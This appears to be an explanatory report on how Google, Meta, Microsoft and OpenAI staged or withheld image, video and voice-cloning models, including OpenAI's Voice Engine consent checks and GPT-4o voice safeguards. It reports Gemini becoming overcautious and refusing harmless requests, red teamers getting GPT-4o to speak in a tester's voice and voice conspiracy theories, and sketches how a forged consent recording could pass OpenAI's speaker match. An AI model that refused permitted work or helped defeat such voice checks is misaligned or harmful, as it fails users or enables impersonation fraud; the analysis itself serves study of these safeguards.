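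Withholding a model addresses misuse better than it addresses bias. It keeps the tool from people who would misuse it, at least until a substitute appears. It also spares the public from biased pictures, but it doesn't fix the model, and it keeps out the outside researchers who could measure the bias. Saharia and colleagues recognised this drawback and said they would look for a way to balance outside auditing against the risks of unrestricted access.

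Auditing the data was slow too. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) covered the whole collection, while earlier studies had generally examined only part of it or only its text. One of those studies, from 2023, sampled captions from LAION-400M and its larger successor, LAION-2B, and its results suggested that hateful text was more common in LAION-2B. If so, gathering more data from the same kind of source increases the share of hateful text.

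### How Google let users in

On 2 November 2022 Google previewed two Imagen features for AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying out experimental AI, as reported in 9to5Google's *AI Test Kitchen adding text-to-image demos as Google releases short stories co-written* (2022). Users could design an imaginary city in City Dreamer, and in Wobble they could design a monster and make it dance. The app was available in six countries. Gizmodo described the demo as extremely limited and noted that Google had until then kept Imagen from the public. The limits left little room for misuse such as impersonation. By then anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it without such limits.

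Google next offered Imagen to businesses. On 10 May 2023 it gave a group it called trusted testers access to the model on Vertex AI, its cloud service for building AI products. In *Google Cloud advances generative AI at I/O* (2023), June Yang, a Google Cloud vice-president, described uses such as product pictures and marketing, and said content moderation was built in.

On 18 July Google declared Imagen "generally available", but Barkley (2023), in *Google Cloud expands availability of enterprise-ready generative AI*, explained that customers had to get onto an approved list through their sales representative to generate or edit images. All customers could use Imagen to caption pictures or answer questions about them. Approval could still cover many people. The advertising group Omnicom planned to give more than 17,000 trained staff access through its own software.

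Barkley, a product director at Google Cloud, also wrote that Google had "implemented safety filters for bias, toxicity, and other harmful content" in its generative products. Nine months earlier, Google's researchers had called bias hard to filter, and he did not explain what had changed. A filter can block a request that contains a slur, but it can do little about bias like that in the lawyer pictures.

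Ordinary users got access in October 2023, when Google let adults in the United States who were in its AI search trial make pictures from the search box. In December Google gave approved cloud customers an improved version, Imagen 2, as AI News (2023) reported. Android Central's *Google unveils Imagen 2 text-to-image generation for Vertex AI* adds that Google had guardrails against harmful requests and offered invisible watermarks through SynthID, a tool from its DeepMind laboratory. On 1 February 2024, 20 months after the first Imagen paper, Google put Imagen 2 into its chatbot, Bard, and into a free website called ImageFX.

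Google had said in 2022 that it would not release Imagen for public use "without further safeguards in place". The list of approved customers, the filters and the watermarks mostly address misuse. By the end of 2023 approved customers could use the model, but Google no longer described the training data as it had in 2022, so it is much harder to judge whether Google also fixed the data. PetaPixel's *Google’s Latest AI Image Generator Does Text and Logos Too* (2023) reported that Google had not disclosed what it trained Imagen 2 on or whether creators could opt out. PetaPixel suspected that Google was avoiding copyright trouble, and noted that Google promised to protect cloud customers against copyright claims.

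### The pause on Gemini's pictures of people

On 22 February 2024, three weeks after Imagen 2 reached Bard, which Google had since renamed Gemini, Google paused the chatbot's generation of images of people. Users who asked for historical figures had received plainly inaccurate pictures, including some of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War. Users could still generate other images.

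Prabhakar Raghavan, a Google senior vice-president, explained the next day that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Neither problem involved misuse or deepfakes.

The pause therefore differs from the 2022 holdback in both timing and cause. The 2022 papers had reported a bias towards lighter skin and Western stereotypes, and Google tuned Gemini to correct that kind of bias. The tuning failed because the variety that suits a request for "a lawyer" is wrong for "a German soldier in 1943". Google could have found the fault before release by testing a modest set of historical requests, so a longer holdback would have helped only if it had included such a test.

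Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people for six months. During that time it offered selected cloud customers a preview of Imagen 3, having already given one to selected creators. VentureBeat listed photorealistic people among the model's improvements. On 28 August 2024 Gemini began generating images of people again for paying English-language subscribers. Google still refused photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, depictions of children, and very gory, violent or sexual scenes. These rules address misuse more than the errors that caused the pause.

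### Veo and what the public can use now

Google never released Imagen Video, Phenaki or Lumiere under those names. In May 2024 it announced a new video model, Veo, and listed all three among the work it built on. Selected creators got access first, through a waiting list. Cloud customers got a preview in December 2024. Subscribers to Gemini's paid plan got Veo 2 in April 2025, two and a half years after the Imagen Video paper. Veo 3, released in May 2025, added sound, including speech.

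Google turned its limits on generating people into a setting. In 2025, developers using its image and video models through its API could choose no people, adults only, or people of all ages, though not every option was available for every feature. Customers in the European Union and Britain could not choose all ages.

Anyone with a Gemini account can now make pictures, and by the end of 2025 paying subscribers could make eight-second Veo clips with sound. Gemini has let users edit uploaded photographs since April 2025, and when Google upgraded the feature that August, it advertised how well the tool preserved a person's likeness. In 2022 Google's researchers had treated the unauthorised use of someone's likeness as a reason to withhold their models. Google now relies on usage rules, filters and watermarks to prevent it. It has not released the weights of Imagen, Parti, Imagen Video, Phenaki,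 Lumiere or Veo.

### Imagen's authors and the founding of Ideogram

In August 2023, four of the Imagen paper's fourteen authors, Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia and Jonathan Ho, launched Ideogram, a company whose image generator was immediately available to the public. All four had also worked on Imagen Video. Ideogram became known for putting legible words into pictures, which had been one of Imagen's strengths. When it launched, Google's customers still needed a sales representative's approval to generate images.

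The four may have left because Google would not release their work, and the timing fits, but the link is not established. Researchers with their record could also raise money easily in 2023, and many left large companies that year for that reason alone.

A dispute at Google over a chatbot is better documented. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 after Google declined to release the chatbot they had built, and Shazeer later complained that large companies see too much risk to their brand to launch anything fun. His remark suggests that Google was also worried about its reputation in those years, in addition to the ethical concerns in the papers, though he was not talking directly about Imagen.

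### Similar decisions at Meta and Microsoft

Meta showed Make-A-Video, a text-to-video system, a few days before Google showed Imagen Video. Meta also withheld its code, but Stuff (2022) noted that people could at least sign up for access. The Decoder reported that Meta's reasons were similar to Google's and that it had mentioned a possible demo.

Companies were stricter with voice cloning. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper and audio samples for VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from a three-second recording, but did not release the model. Meta did much the same in June 2023 with Voicebox, which needed only two seconds. Meta cited the risk of misuse and described a classifier it had built to tell Voicebox's speech from real recordings.

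In April 2024 Microsoft presented VASA-1, which turns one photograph of a face and a recording of speech into a video of that person talking. Microsoft used artificial faces for almost all of its demonstrations, so those samples did not impersonate anyone. It said it would not release a demo, a product or further technical details until it was certain that people would use the technology responsibly and in line with proper regulation.

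Google could work towards its condition for releasing Imagen Video by reducing the model's bias and measuring the result. Microsoft's condition for VASA-1 depends on how people outside the company behave and on laws it can't write itself. No developer could be certain of either, so the condition, taken literally, would keep VASA-1 unreleased permanently.

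## OpenAI gave Voice Engine only to chosen partners

Microsoft and Meta did not release their voice-cloning models. OpenAI began selling access to its model, Voice Engine, in 2023, but without the cloning feature. When the company announced Voice Engine publicly on 29 March 2024, the model had been supplying ChatGPT's voices for six months.

### A launch that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and first tested it on a mix of public and private voice samples. In June 2024, it said it had kept the output of those tests for internal use and had not trained its products on it. From the summer of 2023, OpenAI showed the prototype to senior policymakers around the world and discussed the risks with them.

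In May 2023 OpenAI began a search for ChatGPT voices that involved actors, talent agencies and casting directors. It released the voices to users that September. In November it opened its text-to-speech service to developers, who could pick a preset voice but could not supply a voice sample.

In late 2023 OpenAI began privately testing voice cloning with a few partners. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, OpenAI meant to release it more widely on 7 March 2024 by adding it to its API under the name Custom Voices. Up to 100 developers would have got access, chosen for apps that had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways. OpenAI had also set prices, which worked out at roughly a dollar for an hour of speech, according to *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual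 Generative Voice Engine* by Slator, which covers the translation industry.

The launch did not happen, and when OpenAI announced the model three weeks later, about ten developers had access and nobody else could apply. A spokesperson said the company had scaled back the release after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creative workers, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. OpenAI did not publish their feedback, so it is unclear whether they wanted better safeguards or no release at all.

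OpenAI had not given up on selling the technology. It applied to trademark the name Voice Engine on 19 March, 12 days after the planned launch date, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024).

### What 15 seconds of speech made possible

OpenAI named five partners in its March announcement. The last column below is an inference from the uses it described.

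| Partner | Use | Did it need a particular person's voice? |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Learning, an education company | Voice-overs for children's lessons and spoken replies to pupils | No, a wider range of voices |
| HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses | Translating a speaker's video into other languages | Yes |
| Dimagi, which makes tools for community health workers | Spoken feedback in workers' own languages, including Swahili and Sheng | No, a wider range of languages |
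| Livox, which makes communication apps for disabled people | Voices for people who cannot speak | Not necessarily; users chose a voice that suited them |
| Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute, part of the Lifespan hospital group | Restoring the voices of patients with speech impairments | Yes |

The hospital project was possible because Voice Engine needed only a short sample. A young patient had lost her fluent speech to a vascular brain tumour, and her doctors recreated her voice from a video she had recorded for a school project. A method that needed hours of studio recording could not have helped her, because she could no longer make the recordings. But an impostor can also copy a voice from an old video, without the speaker's knowledge.

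When translating speech, the model kept the speaker's accent, so a French speaker's English came out with a French accent. Spotify used the technology to translate podcasts by hosts such as Lex Fridman, The Straits Times reported.

The evidence on quality came mostly from OpenAI. Bloomberg could not tell a clone of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, from his real voice, but OpenAI had supplied the clip. Jeff Harris, a product lead at OpenAI, called the result "basically a human-calibre voice" if the audio set-up was right. That is plausible, given how well commercial clones did in later listening tests, but outsiders could not try Voice Engine on their own samples.

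### The partners' terms and the two conditions for wide release

OpenAI attached these terms to the preview:

- Partners could not impersonate a person or organisation without consent or a legal right to do so.
- They needed explicit and informed consent from the person whose voice they copied.
- They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices.
- They had to tell listeners clearly that the voice was AI-generated.
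- OpenAI put an inaudible watermark in the audio, so that it could later tell whether Voice Engine had produced a recording.
- OpenAI monitored how partners used the model.

OpenAI relied on its partners to get speakers' consent and to disclose that the voices were AI-generated. It did not describe any technical check that a speaker had agreed. That is tolerable with ten partners, since a company can know each of them and cut one off. OpenAI also barred partners from letting users create their own voices. Without that ban, a single partner could have let millions of people OpenAI had not vetted clone voices.

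The watermark helps only after the audio has been used, and someone has to get a copy of the suspicious clip to OpenAI. A negative result shows only that OpenAI's tool did not find its own watermark.

OpenAI thought any company's wide release of this kind of technology should include two more safeguards. One was a check that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice to the service. The other was a "no-go voice list", software that detects and blocks new voices that sound too much like a prominent person's. OpenAI did not promise to release Voice Engine once it had built these safeguards, and it said it might never release it widely.

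The list could have stopped someone from using Voice Engine to clone Joe Biden. It would not cover private people such as the finance chief of an engineering firm or somebody's daughter, whose voices a fraudster is more likely to want, so they depend entirely on the consent check.

The list also needs a similarity cut-off. Blocking every faint resemblance would turn away ordinary people who happen to sound like a senator, while blocking only near-identical voices would let a fair imitation through. OpenAI did not say what cut-off it would use or who would count as prominent.

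### Four requests to everyone else

In the same announcement, OpenAI encouraged four changes outside the company: ending voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information, exploring policies to protect people's voices, teaching the public what AI can do, and speeding up ways to trace where audio and video come from. All four have seen some progress, though little of it can be attributed to OpenAI's request.

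Banks have been slow to drop voice checks. In November 2024 the BBC reported that one of its journalists had passed the voice checks at two British banks with a clone of her own voice. In July 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's request, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authentication, and that this terrified him. He did not say how many still did or how many had stopped.

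Lawmakers have done more, and some acted earlier. The United States banned unsolicited robocalls with AI voices in February 2024. Entrepreneur reported that Tennessee had also just passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitation. California followed in September 2024 with laws that restrict digital copies of performers, including dead ones. These laws mainly protect performers and people who receive unwanted calls. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give everyone in the United States rights over digital copies of their voice, had not passed by the end of 2025.

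Public education is harder to judge. Most people already worry about AI fakes, but they can't pick out a cloned voice by ear. Knowing that a voice may be fake is still useful if it makes them hang up and call back.

OpenAI has made some progress on tracing. In July 2026 it began putting SynthID, Google's watermark, into supported audio from its newest voice model, and its public verification tool can now detect that mark, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Businesses can build the same check into their own software. The watermark's stated purpose in 2024 was to let OpenAI identify its own audio, so a public tool is an improvement. It still falls well short of OpenAI's 2024 aim that people should always know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI, because a fraudster can use a cloning tool that adds no watermark, and most phone calls leave the victim with no file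 to check.

### From preview to Custom Voices

OpenAI kept the restrictions after the American election in November 2024. In March 2025, a year after the announcement, it told TechCrunch that it was still testing Voice Engine with a limited set of partners, and BGR found the same in May. By then the partners' uses included customer support, video game characters and AI avatars as well as speech therapy and language learning.

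OpenAI had cited the election year as one reason for caution. That may help explain why it cancelled the March 2024 launch, but not why it kept voice cloning restricted for months after the vote. Concern about impersonation fraud, which continues between elections, would better explain the longer restriction. OpenAI may also have lost interest in Voice Engine as a product. By May 2024 it had shown GPT-4o, a newer model that produces speech itself, and it decided to limit that model to preset voices too.

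In December 2025 OpenAI announced wider access to Custom Voices. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) presented it as a way for companies to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice". Only "eligible customers" could use it, and they had to apply through OpenAI's sales staff. Access was restricted much as it had been in 2024, but OpenAI now promoted the technology for brands rather than for patients and schoolchildren.

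Custom Voices probably continues the Voice Engine project, because both copy a voice from a short recording and TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had planned to use the name Custom Voices for the cancelled 2024 launch. But Salama did not mention Voice Engine, and Custom Voices runs on newer speech models, so OpenAI may have kept the idea and replaced the technology.

OpenAI will shut down its older text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027, according to its *Text to speech*. They include tts-1, which dates from November 2023, when OpenAI launched the text-to-speech service using Voice Engine. tts-1 is probably still Voice Engine under a product name. If so, OpenAI will retire Voice Engine without ever having opened its cloning feature to the public.

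In July 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Live, a voice model that can listen and talk at the same time. ChatGPT users get only preset voices, and OpenAI says it has safeguards to stop the model from imitating real people. When OpenAI offered GPT-Live to developers that September, companies that wanted a custom voice still had to ask its sales team whether they were eligible, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

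On 16 October OpenAI opened another route, prompt-to-voice, to all API customers. A customer describes a voice, such as that of a calm adult with an American accent and a raspy texture, and the system creates it without a recording. The feature works only with GPT-Live. Each organisation can create up to 100 of these voices, including any that its app makes for its own customers.

With this, OpenAI has in effect released the safer half of the 2024 feature to most users. It gives them part of what three of the five original partners apparently wanted, which was more variety than the preset voices offered. It is much less useful to a fraudster because there is no sample to copy. A description can specify age, pitch and accent, but matching a particular person's voice would take luck and many attempts.

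### How OpenAI checks that a speaker agreed

Copying a voice from a recording now takes five steps, which OpenAI describes in its developer guide:

1. An organisation contacts OpenAI's sales team, and OpenAI decides whether it is eligible.
2. The speaker records a consent statement, reading a fixed phrase word for word. The guide gives the phrase in 16 languages. In it, the speaker claims to own the voice and agrees that OpenAI may use it to create a synthetic voice model.
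3. The organisation uploads this recording and receives an identification number for it.
4. The organisation uploads a separate sample of the same person's speech, of up to 60 seconds, together with that number.
5. OpenAI compares the two recordings and rejects the request if the speakers do not match. Otherwise it creates a voice that the organisation can use again.

This improves on the 2024 terms, which only required partners to obtain consent. Someone who finds a stranger's interview online now has a voice sample but not the consent statement. Recording the statement themselves would not work, because their voice would not match the sample.

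An impostor could forge the recording of the phrase by using a rival cloning service to make the victim's voice read it. OpenAI's check would then compare a clone with a real recording of the same person, and software that only matches speakers would probably accept many clones, as Tang and Groh expect. OpenAI asked banks to stop trusting voices as proof of identity for much the same reason.

A fraudster who can do this already has a clone, which limits what they gain. They might still want a better copy, or one that GPT-Live can use in a live conversation. They would also have to pass the eligibility review and would leave a customer account behind.

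A fixed consent phrase makes forgery easier because an attacker can prepare the audio in advance or splice it together from a public figure's speeches. Anyone who obtains a genuine consent recording can also try uploading it again from another account. Requiring the speaker to read a random sentence live within a few seconds would block old and spliced recordings, though not a fast cloning tool. OpenAI describes no such step in its guide, but it may run checks that it doesn't publish, since publishing them would help attackers.

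Even a genuine recording may not show that the speaker understood what they were agreeing to. The consent phrase names OpenAI but not the company that will use the voice, and it gives no purpose or end date. The same consent can also cover several voices if the speaker makes more than one attempt. A call-centre worker might read the phrase because a manager asked, without understanding that the company could keep using the voice after the worker left. A contract may settle those questions, but OpenAI's software cannot check whether one exists or whether the worker read it.

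An impressionist could honestly pass every check by recording both the phrase and the sample in a good imitation of a famous politician, because the recordings would match and come from the same person. The list of prominent voices would be the natural defence against this.

The procedure can also shut out people who would benefit. The young patient in the hospital project had lost her fluent speech, so she might not have been able to read the phrase exactly, and her voice might no longer have matched the one in the school video. OpenAI could make exceptions for hospitals, but its guide describes none. A stricter consent check would probably make this worse, since a live test is hardest for people who struggle to speak.

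### The 2024 terms and today's product

By November 2026 OpenAI had carried some of its 2024 safeguards over into its voice products.

| OpenAI's position in 2024 | Voices copied from a recording | Voices made from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker must consent | Recorded statement, matched to the sample | No speaker involved; customers may not reproduce a person's voice without express consent |
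| Listeners must know the voice is AI-generated | Yes | Yes |
| No tools for users to make their own voices | Up to 20 voices per organisation, too few for a mass-market cloning app | Apps may make voices for their customers, within the limit of 100 |
| Watermark | On supported GPT-Live audio | On supported GPT-Live audio |
| Wide release needs a check that the speaker knowingly agrees | Partly in place | Does not apply |
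| Wide release needs a list of prominent voices that may not be copied | None described | None described; customers must not ask for a named person's voice |

OpenAI has not widely released the feature that copies voices from recordings, so it has not broken its own conditions for that feature. It has built most of a consent check but has not publicly described a list of prominent voices. For now, staff decisions about which organisations are eligible serve the purpose of that list. OpenAI doesn't publish the criteria, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are. A careful reviewer could catch things that software would miss, such as a political consultant with no obvious need for a clone, but reviewing each customer would be hard to sustain if OpenAI opened the feature to everyone.

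The company also keeps some control after approving a customer. According to Slator, Harris said in 2024 that OpenAI discarded the 15-second clip after answering a request. The current system instead saves each voice under its own number, and OpenAI's guide provides for revoking voices. This makes abuse easier to stop, but requires storing something that can be used to generate speech in a real person's voice.

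The missing list matters more for voices made from a description, because every API customer can use the feature. A customer might describe a celebrity's voice closely enough to get a resemblance without naming the celebrity. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid reproducing a real person's voice this way without consent, but a contractual rule does not detect violations. The same terms exclude prompt-to-voice from OpenAI's usual promise to protect API customers against intellectual-property claims, so a customer whose invented voice sounds like an actor's would have to handle the actor's legal claims without that protection.

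## OpenAI delayed Advanced Voice Mode and limited its voices

On 13 May 2024, about six weeks after announcing Voice Engine, OpenAI demonstrated a new voice feature for ChatGPT, which it later called Advanced Voice Mode. Axios (2024) described the assistant singing, reading a story dramatically and calming a nervous user before a speech. The voice came from GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound together.

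That day, people could send GPT-4o text and images and get text back. OpenAI held back speech output while it worked on infrastructure, usability and safety, according to *Hello GPT-4o* (2024). It promised paying subscribers a test version "in the coming weeks", with preset voices only.

### From the demonstration to the autumn rollout

OpenAI planned to start the test in late June, but on 25 June it postponed the start by a month. At the end of July, 11 weeks after the demonstration, it let a small group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, into the test. OpenAI notified them by email and in the app, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI opens limited access to ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode on mobile* noted that it was unclear how the company had picked them.

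OpenAI had said all Plus subscribers would have access by the autumn, and it began the wider rollout on 24 September. It left out the European Union, Britain and a few other European countries at first, and subscribers in the EU got access in late October.

Regulation is a more likely cause of the European delay than fear of deepfakes, since OpenAI was already offering the same voices with the same safeguards elsewhere. The EU's AI Act, which had just become law, restricts software that infers people's emotions at work or in school, and OpenAI had advertised a voice mode that responds to emotion. OpenAI did not confirm that this was the reason.

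### Refusing content and serving millions

VentureBeat's *OpenAI delays release of new ChatGPT voice mode* published OpenAI's full statement of 25 June. The company said it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch". For example, it was working on the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". It was also improving the user experience and preparing its servers to handle millions of people while replying in real time.

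Limited server capacity is a poor explanation for the one-month postponement, because the June test was meant only for a small group. It better explains the two months between that test and the wider rollout. GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for ChatGPT's older voice mode with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Overloaded servers would have eliminated that speed advantage.

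The testing schedule supports the safety explanation for the delay. Outside testers were still working on GPT-4o in late June, when OpenAI had planned to launch the feature, so keeping to that date would have left almost no time to fix the problems they found. OpenAI presumably knew the schedule when it made its promise in May, so it may have announced the feature too early.

"Certain content" is also vague. It could mean imitated voices, but OpenAI was also building filters for music and for erotic and violent speech, and it did not say which of them fell short in June. The South China Morning Post called the delay a possible setback for a company trying to stay ahead of its rivals, though some critics treat such delays as marketing.

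### Why a model that speaks directly is harder to restrict

ChatGPT's older voice mode used three models in sequence. The first transcribed the user's speech, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. The text-to-speech model received only the reply's text and a preset voice, so it could not imitate the user. OpenAI could also check the written reply before anyone heard it.

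GPT-4o does all of this in one network. It takes in the user's speech as sound and generates the reply a small piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything that came before. It can therefore pick up a tone of voice or answer with a laugh, which the older system could not do. But the model now predicts its own speech partly from the user's voice. Recordings of real conversations switch between speakers, so a model trained to continue them can plausibly continue as the wrong speaker.

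In a clip from testing that OpenAI published, GPT-4o interrupts its reply with a shout of "No!" and then continues in a voice like the tester's, according to All Things How. The tester was not trying to trick the model. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* suggested that background noise in the tester's recording had triggered the change. OpenAI called such cases rare.

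GPT-4o is unlikely to do a user much harm by speaking in their own voice. The greater danger is that a fraudster could play a recording of someone else into the microphone and try to get GPT-4o to keep speaking in that voice. OpenAI considered the risks very similar to those of Voice Engine. It could simply withhold Voice Engine's cloning feature, but every spoken question to GPT-4o is a voice sample, so OpenAI had to suppress an ability the model already had.

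Checking the words is not enough either, because a transcript of the "No!" clip would show an ordinary reply with an odd interjection, but not that the speaker had changed.

### Training on preset voices and checking the speaker

OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), about nine days after the test began. The report describes two main safeguards against imitated voices.

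OpenAI built the first safeguard into the model. Before each conversation, GPT-4o receives a system message, a set of instructions from the developer that includes a sample of the chosen preset voice. In the last stage of training, OpenAI showed the model example replies spoken in that voice. This taught it to keep to the preset voice, but this kind of training reduces faults without eliminating them.

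The second safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that checks whether the speaker in GPT-4o's audio matches the preset voice. It runs while the model is generating audio because the user hears the speech almost as soon as the model produces it. If the voices do not match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation. OpenAI did not disclose how much audio the classifier needs, so a short burst of the wrong voice may still get through.

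Preset voices make this check much simpler than screening against the list of prominent voices that OpenAI wanted for Voice Engine. The classifier only has to determine whether the speaker is the chosen actor, so it protects private people as well as public figures.

OpenAI also blocked audio that contained music and, for the July test, instructed the model not to sing, although the May demonstration had included singing. It ran its existing text filters over transcripts of what users and the model said. It trained GPT-4o not to identify people from their voices. The released model correctly refused such requests 98% of the time, up from 83% for an early version. It was still allowed to recognise famous quotations and did so in 83% of the cases where it should have.

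According to the system card, testers also found signs that the safeguards in general worked less well with poor recordings, background noise or echoes, and interruptions, all of which are common on a phone. OpenAI called this evidence anecdotal and gave no rates.

### What the red teamers did

OpenAI used more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model produce prohibited or harmful output. It had put the number at just over 70 when it demonstrated the model in May 2024. The red teamers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them, and worked in four phases from early March to late June.

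| Phase | Red teamers | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, one question and one answer at a time |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safeguards, including longer conversations |
| 3 | 65 | Candidates for release with improved safeguards |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in real-time conversation through the iPhone app |

The tester counts for the four phases add up to 170, presumably because some people took part in more than one. The testers covered about a dozen subjects besides fraud and impersonation, from bias to copyright, so probably far fewer concentrated on voice cloning. The first three phases used an internal tool. Only the last included the noise, pauses and interruptions of an actual call, when the model was most likely to depart from its preset voice.

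Red teamers also got GPT-4o to repeat false information and produce conspiracy theories aloud, and some feared that an emotional voice would make these more convincing. Preset voices don't reduce this risk, since a lie can persuade without imitating anyone. OpenAI tested persuasion by surveying more than 3,800 people in American states with safe Senate races. AI audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips recorded by a human, and AI conversations 65% as much as human ones. OpenAI rated the voice low risk for persuasion. The result applies to GPT-4o in 2024 and provides little evidence about stronger models released since.

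### False alarms when violations are rare

OpenAI reported the speaker classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that were real violations, and its recall, the share of real violations that it flagged.

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

A recall of 1.0 means that the classifier missed nothing in OpenAI's own tests, which covered other preset voices, clips in which GPT-4o had picked up a voice from the user's audio, and a range of human recordings. OpenAI counted only "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice and did not publish the number of clips. The number matters because even a classifier that caught all of 500 violations could have a true miss rate of up to about 0.6%.

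The precision figure is easier to misread, because it depends on how many of the test clips were violations. OpenAI did not publish that either. For the sake of an example, assume that half were, and that there were 1,000 clips in all:

1. There are 500 violations, and with a recall of 1.0 the classifier flags all of them.
2. With a precision of 0.96, those 500 make up 96% of everything it flagged. It therefore flagged about 521 clips, and 21 of them were harmless.
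3. There were 500 harmless clips, so the false-alarm rate is 21 in 500, or about 4%.

Written generally, with *v* for the share of test clips that are violations:

false-alarm rate = *v* / (1 − *v*) × recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Violations are much rarer in real use. If 1 clip in 10,000 is a violation, a million clips contain 100 violations, and the classifier catches them all. It also flags about 4% of the other 999,900 clips, which is roughly 41,700 false alarms. Precision therefore falls from 96% to about 0.24%, although the classifier itself hasn't changed.

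These figures assume that half the test clips were violations. If only a tenth were, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.5%, and about 2% of alarms in real use would be genuine. For half of those alarms to be genuine, only about one test clip in 400 could have been a violation, which seems unlikely for a test that drew on so many kinds of wrong voice.

It makes sense to put recall first here and accept many false alarms, because a false alarm ends a conversation while a miss could let someone clone a voice. OpenAI admitted that the system was ending more non-English conversations than necessary, and treated this as a usability problem. But on these numbers, OpenAI could not treat an alarm as evidence against the user, because closing every account that set one off would remove hundreds of innocent people for each real case.

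### Scarlett Johansson and the Sky voice

Sky was one of five preset voices ChatGPT had offered since September 2023. After the May demonstration, many people thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman had posted the single word "her" on social media.

Johansson then disclosed that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT and that she had declined. According to Fortune (2024), she said the voice was so similar to hers that her closest friends could not tell the difference, and she took Altman's post as a hint that the likeness was intentional. Her lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May, six days after the demonstration.

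OpenAI denied copying Scarlett Johansson's voice. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), a casting agency called for actors on 10 May 2023 and received more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team shortlisted 14 actors, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, after those sessions, and approached her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the demonstration. According to *Statement from Scarlett Johansson*, the second approach came two days before the demonstration.

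Records reviewed by The Washington Post support OpenAI's account of the casting. According to the report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, the Sky actor's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actor, and the actor's natural voice in her first test recordings sounded identical to Sky. OpenAI therefore very probably did not clone Johansson's voice. But the records do not show whether OpenAI noticed the resemblance later and was happy to benefit from it, and Altman's post and his second approach to Johansson make that possibility harder to dismiss.

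American law can protect a performer in such a case even if nobody copied a recording. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the singer Bette Midler could sue over a Ford advertisement in which another singer deliberately imitated her. The casting dates mattered so much to OpenAI partly because intent was important to that ruling.

None of GPT-4o's voice safeguards would have caught the problem with Sky. The speaker classifier compares the output with the chosen preset voice, and Sky was a preset voice. The actor had agreed to the recording and OpenAI was paying her, but an actor's natural voice can still resemble a celebrity's. Software that compared each new preset voice with those of famous people might have flagged Sky. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether to turn an actor away because of how she naturally speaks.

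OpenAI said that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", a principle that doesn't cover accidental likeness. Altman apologised to Johansson for not communicating better, but not for the voice. The Decoder's *OpenAI begins alpha testing new AI voice feature for ChatGPT Plus* reported that users could choose from four voices when the July test began. These were the original five without Sky.

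### What later voice models kept and changed

OpenAI kept the preset voices, and ChatGPT had nine by the end of the autumn 2024 rollout. When OpenAI released gpt-realtime, a speech model for developers, in August 2025, it added two more, Cedar and Marin, according to VentureBeat's *In crowded voice AI market, OpenAI bets on instruction following*. ChatGPT's own voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model until July 2026, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted, so the 2024 design lasted almost two years.

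GPT-Live replaced it that month. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers started with versions that had no safety training or outside filters, and found voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". This was the opposite of what OpenAI had seen with GPT-4o, even though GPT-Live listens while it talks, which might seem to make drift more likely because the user's voice can reach it in mid-sentence. OpenAI did not explain the result or give figures for how often or how hard the testers tried.

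The 2026 report also has no precision and recall table for the speaker check, so outsiders cannot tell whether false alarms have become rarer. In 2024 the speaker check cut the conversation off. When GPT-Live's safeguards detect something unsafe, they can also steer the reply, interrupt it, play a spoken safety message or show sources of help in text, and they end the call only in higher-risk cases. A false alarm is less disruptive if it redirects the reply instead of ending the call.

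After the early red teaming, OpenAI also shifted its focus to sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, meaning users' dependence on the assistant for companionship or comfort. A tester had shown a hint of such reliance in 2024, telling GPT-4o, "This is our last day together." In one set of deliberately difficult tests, the main GPT-Live model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance and its predecessor scored 0.88, but the difference was not statistically significant.

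On 15 October 2026 OpenAI added several more voices in languages including Hindi, Korean and Mexican Spanish, as well as an English voice called Bubbie, which it based on grandmothers in general, according to Exame's *ChatGPT ganha voz de 'vovó' e promete entender melhor diferentes sotaques* (2026). Each new preset voice could accidentally sound like a real person, and OpenAI has not described any check for that.

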